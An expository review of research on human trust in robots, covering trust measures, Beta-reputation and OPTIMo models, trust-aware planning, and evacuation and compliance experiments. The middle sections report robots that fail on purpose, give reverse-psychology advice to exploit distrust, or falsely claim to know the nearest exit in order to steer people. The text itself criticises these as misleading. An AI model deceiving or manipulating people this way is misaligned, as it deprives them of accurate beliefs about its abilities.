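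Whether people take over from a robot also depends on how confident they are in doing the task themselves. Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that operators rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job by hand. A nurse who rates the robot 8 out of 10 and herself 9 would take over, while a family member who rates the robot 4 and himself 3 would let it continue. An observer who saw only the takeover would wrongly conclude that the nurse trusts the robot less than the family member does.

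Timing is even harder to interpret. Researchers count both a quick decision to accept advice and a slow reaction to an alarm as signs of trust. They assume that a person who reacts slowly had stopped paying attention. Kohn and colleagues report mixed evidence for the alarm measure.

Researchers can take bodily measures without interrupting the task, but they need special equipment and a clear idea of when trust matters. Skin conductance rises with sweat, so electrodes on the hand detect arousal of almost any kind. Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or heart-rate variability as a main measure of trust until researchers have validated them further. They are more positive about eye tracking, which shows how often someone looks at the machine's work. Brain recordings can detect surprise when a machine makes a mistake, but someone who predicted success without trusting the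 machine would be surprised too.

Kohn and colleagues recommend using behavioural measures together with questionnaires, and warn against turning behaviour into a simple proportion. For example, a person may follow four of a robot's five recommendations because she is busy. If a researcher reports this as a "trust rate" of 0.8, it looks like an estimate of the robot's reliability.

### Comparing the signals with what people report

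Handing a task to a robot seems to be among the better signs of trust, since people could have done it themselves. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2020) asked people in an online survey whether they would hand control to a simulated drone. Participants' estimates of the drone's capability and intentions correlated strongly with their overall trust in it.

Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, found that behaviour and trust ratings can also diverge. Twenty-one people supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and forest paths, and could take over the steering at any time. Sessions with more interventions tended to get lower trust ratings. But when participants repeated the same scenes, they intervened about as often as before while their trust ratings changed significantly, so steering records alone would not have shown the change.

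Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, tried to infer trust from movement. Fourteen people held a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt that they believed was a hazardous chemical. The robot varied its speed, height and distance from the person. After each version of the movement, participants said whether they preferred it to the best one so far, which produced 210 comparisons. A computer model predicted these preferences from measures such as reaction time, head direction and how well the person's hand matched the robot's speed. Its best accuracy was 84 per cent.

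That figure is probably too high for real use. Campagna and colleagues added 630 artificial examples, giving each the most common label among its five nearest real examples. They seem to have done this before setting aside a fifth of the data for testing, so about three-quarters of the test cases would also be artificial. The labels are also a problem because they record which motion people preferred. Campagna and colleagues suggest that participants may have liked fast, direct movements better than smooth ones, and a person can prefer a faster robot just to finish sooner, without trusting it more.

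The same signal also meant different things in different people. When they preferred the robot's new motion, one participant paid less attention to the task and another paid more, so a model trained on the first person's data would give wrong estimates for the second.

Alzahrani (2025), in *Measuring Human's Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction*, proposes combining bodily signals, behaviour, mathematical modelling and cultural factors. Combining signals helps if each is affected by different factors other than trust, but often the same factor affects several of them. For example, a difficult task can raise someone's heart rate, slow her decisions and make her accept whatever the robot suggests.

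### Trust as a running total

A mathematical model can estimate trust from the robot's record without cameras or electrodes. In the model that Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose, a person's trust after task *i* is a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution:

trust*ᵢ* ~ Beta(α*ᵢ*, β*ᵢ*), with mean α*ᵢ* / (α*ᵢ* + β*ᵢ*).

A Beta distribution spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1. Here, α is a running total of good experiences with the robot and β is a running total of bad ones. The larger the two totals, the more narrowly the distribution concentrates around its mean, which is the model's prediction. After each task, one of the totals grows:

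- after a success, α increases by *wˢ* and β stays the same;
- after a failure, β increases by *wᶠ* and α stays the same.

Each person has four parameters: the starting values of α and β, and the weights of a success and a failure. For most people in Guo and Yang's data, a failure had a larger weight than a success.

Suppose the woman starts with α = 6 and β = 2, so her mean trust is 6/8 = 0.75. A success has weight 1 and a failure has weight 2. If the robot fails once, β rises to 4 and her trust falls to 6/10 = 0.60. One success then raises it to 7/11, or about 0.64, and it takes six successes in all to return to 12/16 = 0.75.

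She has the same mean trust as at the start but a longer history, so another failure would lower it only to 12/18, or about 0.67. Trust in the model therefore becomes more stable with experience. A failure also has less effect when trust is already low. Someone with α = 1 and β = 4 has a mean trust of 0.20. A success would raise it by 0.13, while a failure would lower it by only 0.06, even though the failure has twice the weight.

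If the robot always succeeds with the same probability *r*, trust approaches

*r wˢ* / (*r wˢ* + (1 − *r*) *wᶠ*).

With *r* = 0.9 and the same weights, this is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. Whenever failures weigh more than successes, trust settles below the robot's reliability, however long the person uses it. This gap may not be undertrust, because Guo and Yang fitted the model to trust ratings, not estimates of the robot's success rate.

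The model was tested on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. The drones warned of threats in their camera images, and these warnings were 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. Participants rated their trust after every trial. For each person, the model learned typical parameters from the other 38, then adjusted them using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating afterwards. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models.

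The model with an error of 0.139 was OPTIMo, which normally also uses data on when people intervene. Guo and Yang removed that part to give all three models the same information, so the result does not show which model is better when OPTIMo is used in full. They also did not test the simplest alternative, which is to assume that trust stays at its last reported value. That might have worked well for the four participants who almost always reported very low trust.

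The model still depends on asking people to rate their trust. Its error fell to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Guo and Yang also identified two groups the model did not suit: "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low however well the drones performed.

The model assumes that the robot's ability never changes and that the user learns the result immediately. Guo and Yang themselves give an example of delayed feedback, in which a home robot reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment without knowing that the doctor has moved it. The person trusts the robot until he arrives at the surgery, perhaps weeks after the mistake. The model also treats every task as either a success or a failure. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*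 (2024) instead uses a continuous score to update the trust estimate at each moment of a task.

Neither version includes obligation. In Guo and Yang's equations, a delivery that fails because police have closed the street adds the same amount to β as one that fails because the company broke a promise to maintain the robot. People may react very differently to the two failures.

### Learning from interventions

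Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, in 2015, and Xu describes it in full in his thesis. Every few seconds, it estimates the probability of each possible level of the supervisor's trust in the robot. It uses the robot's performance to predict how trust has changed, then corrects the prediction using the supervisor's actions.

The prediction is

new trust = old trust + *a* + *b* × performance + *c* × change in performance,

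with some random variation. Performance runs from 0 to 1. For one participant in the drone study, *a* was −0.0089, *b* was 0.0153 and *c* was 0.0029. Three seconds of steady good performance therefore raised trust by 0.0064. When the drone first failed, trust fell by 0.0118, and it fell by another 0.0089 for every three seconds that the failure continued.

OPTIMo then factors in whether the supervisor took over. It calculates the chance of a takeover from the level of trust, any recent change in trust, the person's general tendency to interfere, and outside reasons such as wanting the drone to follow a different road. If someone takes over with no outside reason, the model assigns a higher probability to lower levels of trust. It also uses participants' occasional ratings and the button presses they made to report that they had gained or lost trust.

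For the same participant, with steady trust and no outside reason to take over, the fitted equation gives a 99.6 per cent chance of a takeover when trust is 0.80 and about 0.4 per cent when it is 0.87. A takeover would therefore show that this person's trust had fallen below about 0.83, but would reveal little about how far. In later sessions, OPTIMo was correct in 72 per cent of the time windows when predicting whether this participant was intervening. Its predicted trust ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual ratings, though there were only five to compare.

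OPTIMo improves on counting takeovers because it includes reasons for taking over other than low trust, but it can account only for reasons that someone has recorded. In Xu's study, participants earned points at a tenth of the normal rate while steering. He wanted to discourage them from steering when the drone was doing well, but this also gave them a reason unrelated to trust to leave it alone. Xu also instructed them to disregard the robot's intentions when rating their trust, so OPTIMo learned to predict confidence in the robot's performance, which philosophers such as Annette Baier would call reliance.

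### Robots that plan for their effect on trust

A robot that can estimate trust can also try to change it. In the experiments that Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe, a person and a robot arm cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for something, the person could let it continue or pick the object up instead. The team scored as follows:

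| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person who cares only about the score should let the robot take the glass if she thinks it has more than a 75 per cent chance of succeeding, because at 75 per cent the expected score is zero (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 9 = 0). For the can, the threshold is 67 per cent. She loses nothing by letting the robot try a bottle, however likely she thinks it is to fail.

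Chen and colleagues used a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of actions when something important is hidden, in this case the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot starts with a probability for each trust level and updates these probabilities based on whether the person intervenes. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected total score, accounting for how each result will affect the person's trust and therefore their later decisions.

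The planning robot moved the bottles first and left the glass until last. A comparison robot, which ignored trust, started with the glass because it was worth the most. In an online video experiment with 201 people, participants stepped in 31 per cent less often when the planning robot moved the glass than when the comparison robot did. In an in-person experiment with 20 people and a real robot, the reduction was 71 per cent. The planning robot's teams scored significantly higher in both experiments.

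It is less clear that trust explains the difference. Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early successes have a larger effect, so people who let the comparison robot move the glass at the start gained a lot of trust. A model in which people's decisions depended on trust also fitted the earlier data only slightly better than one without trust (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), and it had more adjustable parameters. Moving the safest objects first may be good practice even for a robot that doesn't model trust.

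In those experiments the robot never failed. Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that dropped the glass nine times in ten and could fail on purpose. It reached for the can first, to test whether the simulated person would step in. If she did not, the robot inferred that she trusted it too much and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that she would step in when it reached for the glass. This plan scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust.

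### Raising trust without deserving it

If a robot can choose actions for their effect on trust, it may gain trust that it does not deserve. Moving three bottles shows very little about whether it can hold a wine glass. The robot in the experiments was good at both, but moving the bottles first would also reassure people about a robot that could handle only bottles. A home robot might deliver a woman's vitamins perfectly for a month, and she might then let it handle her heart medicine without any evidence that it can tell similar packets apart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using a single number for trust in the whole robot is a limitation.

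Chen and colleagues can reply that their robot maximises the team's score and lowers trust when it is too high. This answers the charge that the robot only seeks approval, but it still misleads people. When it drops a bottle on purpose so that the person will do the right thing about the glass, it gives her a false belief about its skill with bottles. Telling her that it often drops glasses would be more honest. Their robot arm could not speak, but a home robot usually can.

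A robot that optimises only the score can also learn to exploit distrust. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scans buildings for threats and advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear. In one version, a person whose trust is 0.2 follows the robot's advice 20 per cent of the time and otherwise does the opposite. If the robot assesses that she needs the gear, it can raise the chance that she wears it from 20 to 80 per cent by advising her not to. If there is a threat, she will see that the advice was wrong and trust the robot even less.

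Guo and colleagues' remedy is to give the robot an extra reward for actions that increase trust, and to shrink that reward as the mission goes on. This makes sense in their simulation, because trust there rises only when the robot's advice turns out to be correct. Outside the simulation, a robot might also gain trust with a pleasant voice or by hiding its mistakes, and the same reward would encourage it to do so.

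Another approach is to give people accurate information. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) describes a planning method that calibrates what the person and the robot believe about each other's intentions and capabilities. In its experiments, the method improved team performance and human trust. A robot that uses it can still influence trust, but by correcting beliefs, which seems much easier to defend. The method also fits Philip Nickel's view that makers owe users sound evidence.

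*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as being at an early stage. Robots seldom use models of human trust to change their behaviour, though researchers have begun to build this in. The review covers 101 papers, selected from 1,916 published between 2013 and 2023, whose models had been tested in an experiment. It distinguishes "natural trust", in which a robot estimates how far others trust it, from "artificial trust", in which the robot decides how far to trust someone else. A robot with artificial trust might notice that a person often drops dishes and offer to carry them while the person lays the cutlery. Vinanzi and colleagues also argue that models meant to predict or influence people need to represent reciprocity, repair after a failure and social signals as well as performance; Guo and Yang's equations,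 for example, do not account for apologies.

### Trust, habit, convenience and lack of choice

Suppose the woman has sent the robot with the medicine every evening for six months. Most behavioural measures would rate her trust as complete, but she may be sending it out of habit, because she dislikes the forty-minute drive, or because she has a compulsory shift and nobody else to ask. Even if she does feel confident, she may be relying on the neighbour with the key, in which case her behaviour shows broad trust rather than strict trust.

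Bodily signals do not establish whether she trusts the robot. If she is calm at eight o'clock, she may trust it or be used to the routine. If she is tense, she may distrust it or be having a bad shift. Guo and Yang's model would give her a high score after a long run of successes, whether or not she ever thought about them. Asking her beforehand about her general attitude does not resolve this either because, as Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, it remains uncertain how far a disposition to trust turns into behaviour.

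So no single measure separates trust from these other causes, but an experimenter can distinguish them better by changing the woman's circumstances. Offering her a free and equally reliable courier for a month would largely rule out convenience and lack of choice as her reasons for using the robot. If she kept sending it, habit or trust would be the more likely explanation. The experimenter could then tell her truthfully that a software update had doubled the robot's failure rate. If she had been relying on its performance out of trust, she should at least hesitate, check more often or try the courier, whereas out of habit she might change nothing. She might also change nothing because she thought the new rate was still good enough, so the experimenter would have to ask her why.

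## Experiments on whether people follow a robot when something is at stake

Engineers at Georgia Tech staged a fire in an office building and had a robot with a poor record point the way out. They wanted to know what people do when they have little time to think, unlike an operator who learns that her robot's failure rate has doubled and can consider this before sending it out again.

### The staged fire at Georgia Tech

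Paul Robinette and four colleagues described the experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, they recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the study's true purpose. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, then filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, so the experiment could test only how people treat a robot that seems autonomous.

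While the volunteers were reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

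In the main experiment, the robot led 13 of the 26 participants straight to the conference room. It led the other 13 into the wrong room first and travelled in a circle twice. All 26 later followed it out. Robinette said that his team had expected people to ignore a robot that had just guided them badly.

The group had only 13 people, and the rate of following could not exceed 100 per cent. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it make such errors, all 13 would still follow it in about 5 per cent of experiments like this one (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The result therefore rules out a collapse in following, but not a modest fall.

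The other 16 volunteers took part in exploratory versions. Five saw the robot break down on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them it was broken. Computerworld reported that all five followed it in the fire. Another five encountered a robot that Wagner describes as immobilized in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. For the last six, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Two obeyed and, according to Gizmodo, squeezed past the furniture. Two more stayed beside the robot.

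In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette reported that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. If the figures for the other versions are right, two of those three had seen the robot point to the dark room, and one had met the immobilized robot. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 27 of the 29 people who saw a failure followed the robot or stood by it, but Robinette's totals imply 26. The difference does not affect the conclusion, though one person matters a good deal in groups of five or six.

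The 26 may not have overtrusted the robot, since it sent them to a real exit. Gizmodo's writer thought that following it was not a serious lapse of judgement, because the robot might have had information that the fire was near the entrance. People tend to leave a building the way they came in, and Wagner's slides link the crush at such exits to the 100 deaths in the 2003 Station nightclub fire. A robot guide that persuades people to use another exit might save lives. Only the dark room clearly tested overtrust, and only two of the six people tested there acted on the robot's directions.

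### Simulations in which people left the robot

The same researchers had run evacuations on a computer and found nearly the opposite. In Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, people recruited online used a keyboard to follow a simulated robot to a meeting room. An alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, and a sign pointed to a marked one about as far away. Of the 56 people whom the robot had led directly to the meeting room, 71 per cent followed it in the emergency. Of the 58 whom it had taken through and around another room first, only 24 per cent did. (Other participants saw a robot that apologised or made promises, which belongs with the research on repairing trust.)

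In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), participants went through two mazes and decided before each one whether to use a robot guide. The robot's performance, good or bad, was the same in both mazes. In one version, participants "survived" only if they got out in time. After a good first round, 29 of 30 participants used the robot again, compared with 31 of 60 after a bad one. It made little difference whether the robot had wandered before finding the exit or had stopped in a corner without finding it.

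In the other version, participants stood to lose a $1 bonus if they were slow, although Robinette and colleagues eventually paid everyone in full. After a bad first round, 42 of 60 used the robot again, but 20 of them did not say that they trusted it. The most common reason they gave was curiosity. Others thought that a bad guide was better than none. The researchers concluded that small sums of money may be a poor way to create risk in studies of trust.

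The experiments in the simulated office and the real one followed similar scenarios, but they differed in their instructions as well as in the smoke. The on-screen instructions reminded participants that they could take any path they wished. The volunteers at Georgia Tech got no such reminder, and according to Wagner's slides, few of them noticed the exit sign.

### Later evacuations

*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which a smoke alarm went off during what participants thought was an ordinary experiment with a robot. The robot then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The researchers tested people alone and in groups, and compared two designs for evacuation robots. People got out faster when several robots shared the work.

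They tested 112 people and report that 95.28 per cent followed the robot. That percentage cannot be a share of 112, because 106 followers would make 94.64 per cent and 107 would make 95.54. It matches 101 out of 106, so six people seem to be missing from the calculation, possibly because they took part in the exploratory studies the paper mentions. Even if all six had refused to follow, the figure would still be 90 per cent.

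Compared with the 2016 experiment, this is much better evidence that people will follow a robot past a nearer exit. It is weaker evidence that they will forgive a robot's mistakes, because the comparisons were between robot designs and between individuals and groups.

Another team replicated an earlier physical evacuation in virtual reality. In *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, for which the researchers registered their plan in advance, people followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded, either in a real building or in a matching virtual one. Their exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot were closely similar in the two settings. Virtual reality also allows scenes that an ethics board would not permit with real smoke. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation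 Scenarios* (2022) describes a fire in which bystanders collapse as the robot leads the participant past clearly marked exits.

People in virtual reality seem to behave like people in a real building, while people in on-screen simulations often do not. But much of this work comes from Wagner and his collaborators. In his 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner wrote that he knew of only one other group that had tested a physical robot with human evacuees. That group, Boukas and co-workers, found in 2015 that their robot could get about 12 per cent of evacuees to follow it.

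### A robot against a crowd

The volunteers in the 2016 fire experiment had nobody else to copy. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2020) tested the effect of a crowd in an online simulation with 480 participants, 60 in each of eight conditions. In half of the conditions, animated people ran to the left while the robot directed the participant to the right. The two exits were equally far away and out of view. The robot either led the participant all the way or stood still and pointed to another robot further on. In half of the conditions, it had earlier taken a figure-of-eight route to a meeting room. The table shows the percentage of participants who followed the robot.

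| Robot's behaviour | No crowd | Crowd going the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Leads the way, no earlier mistake | 75 | 45 |
| Leads the way after a mistake | 60 | 12 |
| Points to the next robot, no earlier mistake | 27 | 2 |
| Points to the next robot after a mistake | 19 | 3 |

When a crowd was present, a smaller share of people followed the robot in every row of the table. When the robot only pointed, nearly everyone ran with the crowd. Following a crowd may be sensible, since the people in it might know something, but crowds tend to jam a single exit, which is the problem such robots are meant to solve.

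After a mistake, a robot can persuade some people to follow it by speaking. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested the robot that leads the way after a mistake, again with a crowd running in the other direction. Without a message, 12 per cent of people followed it. When it asked people to follow because it was an emergency robot, 32 per cent did, and when it said it knew the closest exit, 44 per cent did. Both increases were statistically significant, although the group without a message came from the previous study. The claim about the exit gave people a reason to follow, but it was false, because the two exits were equally far away. A longer message explaining how the robot knew the way persuaded no more people and delayed them by about seven seconds.

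### Odd requests and locked doors

People also comply with robots outside emergencies. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem and colleagues tested whether people would carry out unusual requests from a home robot that had made errors. According to Wagner and colleagues' summary, participants complied despite the errors. Robinette and colleagues point out that Salem's team equated trust with compliance. A participant who complies may trust the robot, or may just think the researcher wants them to comply.

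Wilma Bainbridge and co-workers found that people would throw books in the bin when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over a video link from another room. If they had obeyed only because they thought the robot knew best, the video link should have made little difference. The robot's physical presence seems to have added pressure to obey, much as it is harder to refuse a person face to face.

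In 2017, Booth and co-workers took a robot to the locked door of a student residence, where it asked people to let it in. The students did not know they were in an experiment and had recently received security warnings. According to Wagner and colleagues, about 70 per cent of groups let the robot in, as did about 80 per cent of people who were alone when it posed as a food-delivery robot. Fifteen participants said they had thought the robot might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them had let it in anyway.

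Trust in the robot does not easily explain what the 13 residents did. Some may have thought a bomb possible but very unlikely. They mentioned the possibility in interviews afterwards, so some may have thought of it only when the interviewer raised the subject. Others may have found it awkward to refuse. The risk also differs from the risk in a fire, because the residents were relying only on the robot being harmless, not on its skill.

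*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) tested a situation closer to the prescription errand, in which a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to side with the robot, and most often explained the disagreement by saying that the person had misremembered or overlooked something. They did so whether the robot explained a lot or very little about its performance. The paper interprets these results as a tendency towards overtrust. But a robot that records every dose may well be more accurate than a tired man's memory, in which case believing it is good calibration. To show overtrust, the researchers would need a robot whose record was wrong more often than its users assumed.

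### Why people followed

Wagner explained the 2016 result by saying that people seem to believe robots "know more about the world than they really do". Asked whether they had trusted the robot, 81 per cent of participants indicated that following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people worked out their answer from what they had just done. The maze study gives this some support, since many of its participants used a robot without saying they trusted it.

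Another possibility is that the robot became an authority figure. It had an official-looking sign and lit up when the alarm went off. Robinette told Computerworld that people seem to trust a robot with whatever task it says it can do. The crowd study provides a rough test, because one of its messages appealed to the robot's role and another to its knowledge of the exits. The appeal to knowledge attracted more people (44 per cent against 32), but the difference was not significant, so the result does not show whether people deferred to the robot's role or used its information. Most people in that simulation ignored a robot when a crowd disagreed with it, so any authority it had was limited.

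Time pressure cannot be the whole explanation either, because participants in the simulated office faced a countdown, and three-quarters of those who had seen the robot take a detour still chose another way out. Real smoke may have a different effect. Wagner and colleagues suggest that people under stress fix on the most obvious route and do not consider others, and in the corridor the robot was pointing to the most obvious route. Their account of trust requires a person to recognise that there is an alternative, so participants who never saw the exit sign may not have been trusting the robot.

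The simulations fit this idea quite well. In the crowd study, a mistake by the robot lowered the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points, from 75% to 60%, when they had no other route in view, and by 33 points when a crowd was showing them another way. In the earlier simulation with a marked exit, the share fell by 47 points. A robot's mistakes may discourage people from following it mainly when they can see an alternative. This is only a suggestion, because the studies had different designs, but it would also explain why mistakes made no visible difference in a corridor where few people noticed the sign.

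Participants may also have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe. They gave the fire low scores for realism, and some said the smoke was obviously part of the experiment. Others saw and smelled it but did not feel in immediate danger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports the researchers' related doubts that participants may have been polite, or may have thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study. The virtual-reality replication fits the safety explanation, because people followed the robot about as often where no smoke could hurt them. But people at a keyboard were just as safe, and they often left the robot. Feeling safe may make people less cautious, but they must also have some other reason to follow the robot. A feeling of safety also cannot explain what people did at the student residence, where nobody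 knew there was an experiment.

A reader of the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) objected that guiding someone to a meeting room and guiding someone out of a fire are different tasks, so a robot that is bad at finding conference rooms might still have a reliable map of the exits. This is a good defence of the people who followed the robot, but a weaker explanation of why they did, because participants in the simulated office did count a poor trip to a meeting room against the robot when the alarm went off.

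### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The same reader suggested staging two emergencies. A robot could lead people to a dead end in the first and then offer to guide them in the second. If they followed it again, the explanation couldn't be that it had failed at a different task. The maze study did this on a screen, and about half of the participants stopped relying on the robot. Nobody seems to have tried it with a physical robot and smoke.

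An experimenter could also make sure that half of the participants knew about the marked exit, for instance by asking them to read its sign aloud on the way in. If many of them stopped following a robot that had made mistakes, while the uninformed half followed it as before, narrow attention would better explain why people follow the robot. Replacing the robot with a large lit arrow would test whether the robot itself mattered. Removing the words "Emergency Guide Robot" from the robot would test the effect of its apparent authority.

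It is harder to remove people's confidence in the researchers without really endangering them. Researchers could set off the alarm after paying participants and telling them that the study was over, though some would probably still guess that the emergency was staged. To identify overtrust directly, researchers would have to ask people before the alarm how many times in 100 they expected the robot to find a safe exit, and compare the answers with its actual record.

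### Whether people thought the robot owed them safety

None of these experiments shows that people thought the robot had a duty to them. The researchers recorded where people went and asked whether they trusted the robot, but a person can answer yes only because she expects the robot to know the way.

The nearest evidence comes from participants' comments in the maze study. Some who failed to "survive" the first round were upset with the robot, and others with themselves. Philip Nickel would see anger at the robot as a sign that the participants held it to a standard, but people also get angry when they lose a video game. After using a good robot twice, one participant wrote that they trusted the programmers, not the robot.

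If participants followed the robot because they assumed that the university would not let them come to harm, they may have been relying on an obligation, since researchers have a duty to protect their volunteers and the volunteers may have known it. They would then have been trusting the people who ran the building and the experiment, as de Laat describes in his "zones of trust", and the robot's two circles on the way to the conference room would have given them no reason to stop. The researchers could have checked this by also asking participants, after the alarm, whose fault it would have been if the robot had led them to a locked door.

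## Experiments that vary predictability, control and rule-breaking

In the staged fire, the smoke, the robot's official-looking sign and the researchers' presence may all have influenced where people went. Other experimenters keep the setting fixed and change one thing about the robot, such as how it moves, who seems to be controlling it or whether it keeps a promise. They mostly measure trust with questionnaires, so they learn more about people's opinions of robots than about what people will let robots do.

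### What the pooled studies found

A meta-analysis averages the results of separate studies. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, collected 29 studies from 1996 to 2010. Ten papers reported usable correlations between trust and another factor, and eleven reported usable experiments.

The studies used different trust scales, so Hancock and colleagues converted each result into an effect size. For differences between groups, Cohen's *d* is the difference in average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within each group. For example, if users of a punctual robot give it an average trust score of 74 out of 100, users of a robot that often gets lost give theirs 60, and the standard deviation in each group is 20, then *d* is 14/20 = 0.7. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly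 chosen user of the punctual robot would report more trust than a randomly chosen user of the other one about 69 times in 100, compared with 50 if the robots made no difference. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For correlations, the effect size is *r*, and an *r* of 0.26 means the factor accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in trust (0.26²).

| Factor | Correlation *r* (papers) | Experimental *d* (papers) |
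|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) |
| Robot | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's attributes, such as appearance | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| Human | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

Hancock and colleagues conclude that the robot, and especially its performance, has the greatest influence on trust. The evidence for performance is more limited than its place in the table suggests, because the experimental figure comes from only two studies, although their effects are similar (0.71 and 0.74). The human figure of −0.02 also comes from two studies, with effects of 0.01 and −0.88. Those effects average −0.02 only if the first had about 97 per cent of the weight, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. Hancock and colleagues warn that human characteristics may matter more than so few studies could show.

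The size of an effect also depends on how much the experimenter varied the factor. An experiment that compares a nearly perfect robot with a very poor one will produce a larger *d* than one that compares a poor robot with a mediocre one. Performance may therefore rank first in the table partly because experimenters can easily make a robot fail badly but cannot change a volunteer's personality.

Hancock and colleagues calculated no separate effect for predictability in their meta-analysis. *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, a 2026 review, lists it with reliability and capability among the meta-analysis's performance factors. But a robot can be predictable without being reliable, for example if it fails every evening.

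A 2021 update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, again found that the human, the robot and the context all affect trust, and it identified more factors within each. According to *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, the update found that the robot still influenced trust more than the human did, but some human factors now had a significant effect. It gives the example of a person's satisfaction with the interaction, which must depend a good deal on what the robot did.

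### Who is vulnerable

Lee and See, and Mayer and colleagues, included vulnerability in their definitions of trust. In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues combined 36 effect sizes from 21 studies published between 2011 and 2020 to estimate what vulnerability contributes to trust. The average effect was 0.36 in units similar to *d*, or 0.33 after they removed four extreme results. They estimate that a similar new study would probably find an effect between −0.12 and 0.78, so it could easily find no effect.

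McKenna and colleagues then grouped the studies by the kind of risk people faced. The average effect was 0.49 when people depended on a robot of uncertain competence, 0.26 when a robot asked for personal information, 0.26 in games played for money and 0.13 near a large, heavy robot. They conclude that improving robots' performance is the most promising way to build trust. Only the first average was clearly above zero, but the four averages did not differ significantly in a direct test (p = 0.53), so their ranking could be due to chance.

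The sorting also cannot show how vulnerability affects trust, because most of the experiments varied the robot's voice, gaze or behaviour, and few changed how much people had to lose. To test this, an experimenter would have to keep the robot the same and raise the stakes, for example by letting it carry first five dollars of the participant's money and then fifty.

In two of the studies, the robot rather than the person appeared vulnerable. Martelaro and co-workers found that people building an electronic circuit trusted a robot more when it expressed more vulnerability (0.64). Sebo and co-workers found a similar effect among 105 people when a robot made vulnerable rather than neutral comments during a railway-building game (0.81). A home robot that truthfully says it has trouble with small print gives its owner useful information. But a maker could also script that statement for a robot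 that reads small print well, because people like hearing it.

### Predictable movements, abilities and rules

The woman who sends her robot to her father with his prescription may know that it always waits to the left of the lift without knowing whether it will bring the right pills. Even if she knows that it is accurate with pills, she may not know what it will do if her father asks for tomorrow's dose. Experimenters have mostly studied robots' movements and abilities.

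Unpredictable movement can keep a robot out of use. Hancock and colleagues describe SWORD, a military robot that the United States deployed in Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. We cannot tell from this single case whether they objected to the surprise or to the malfunctions.

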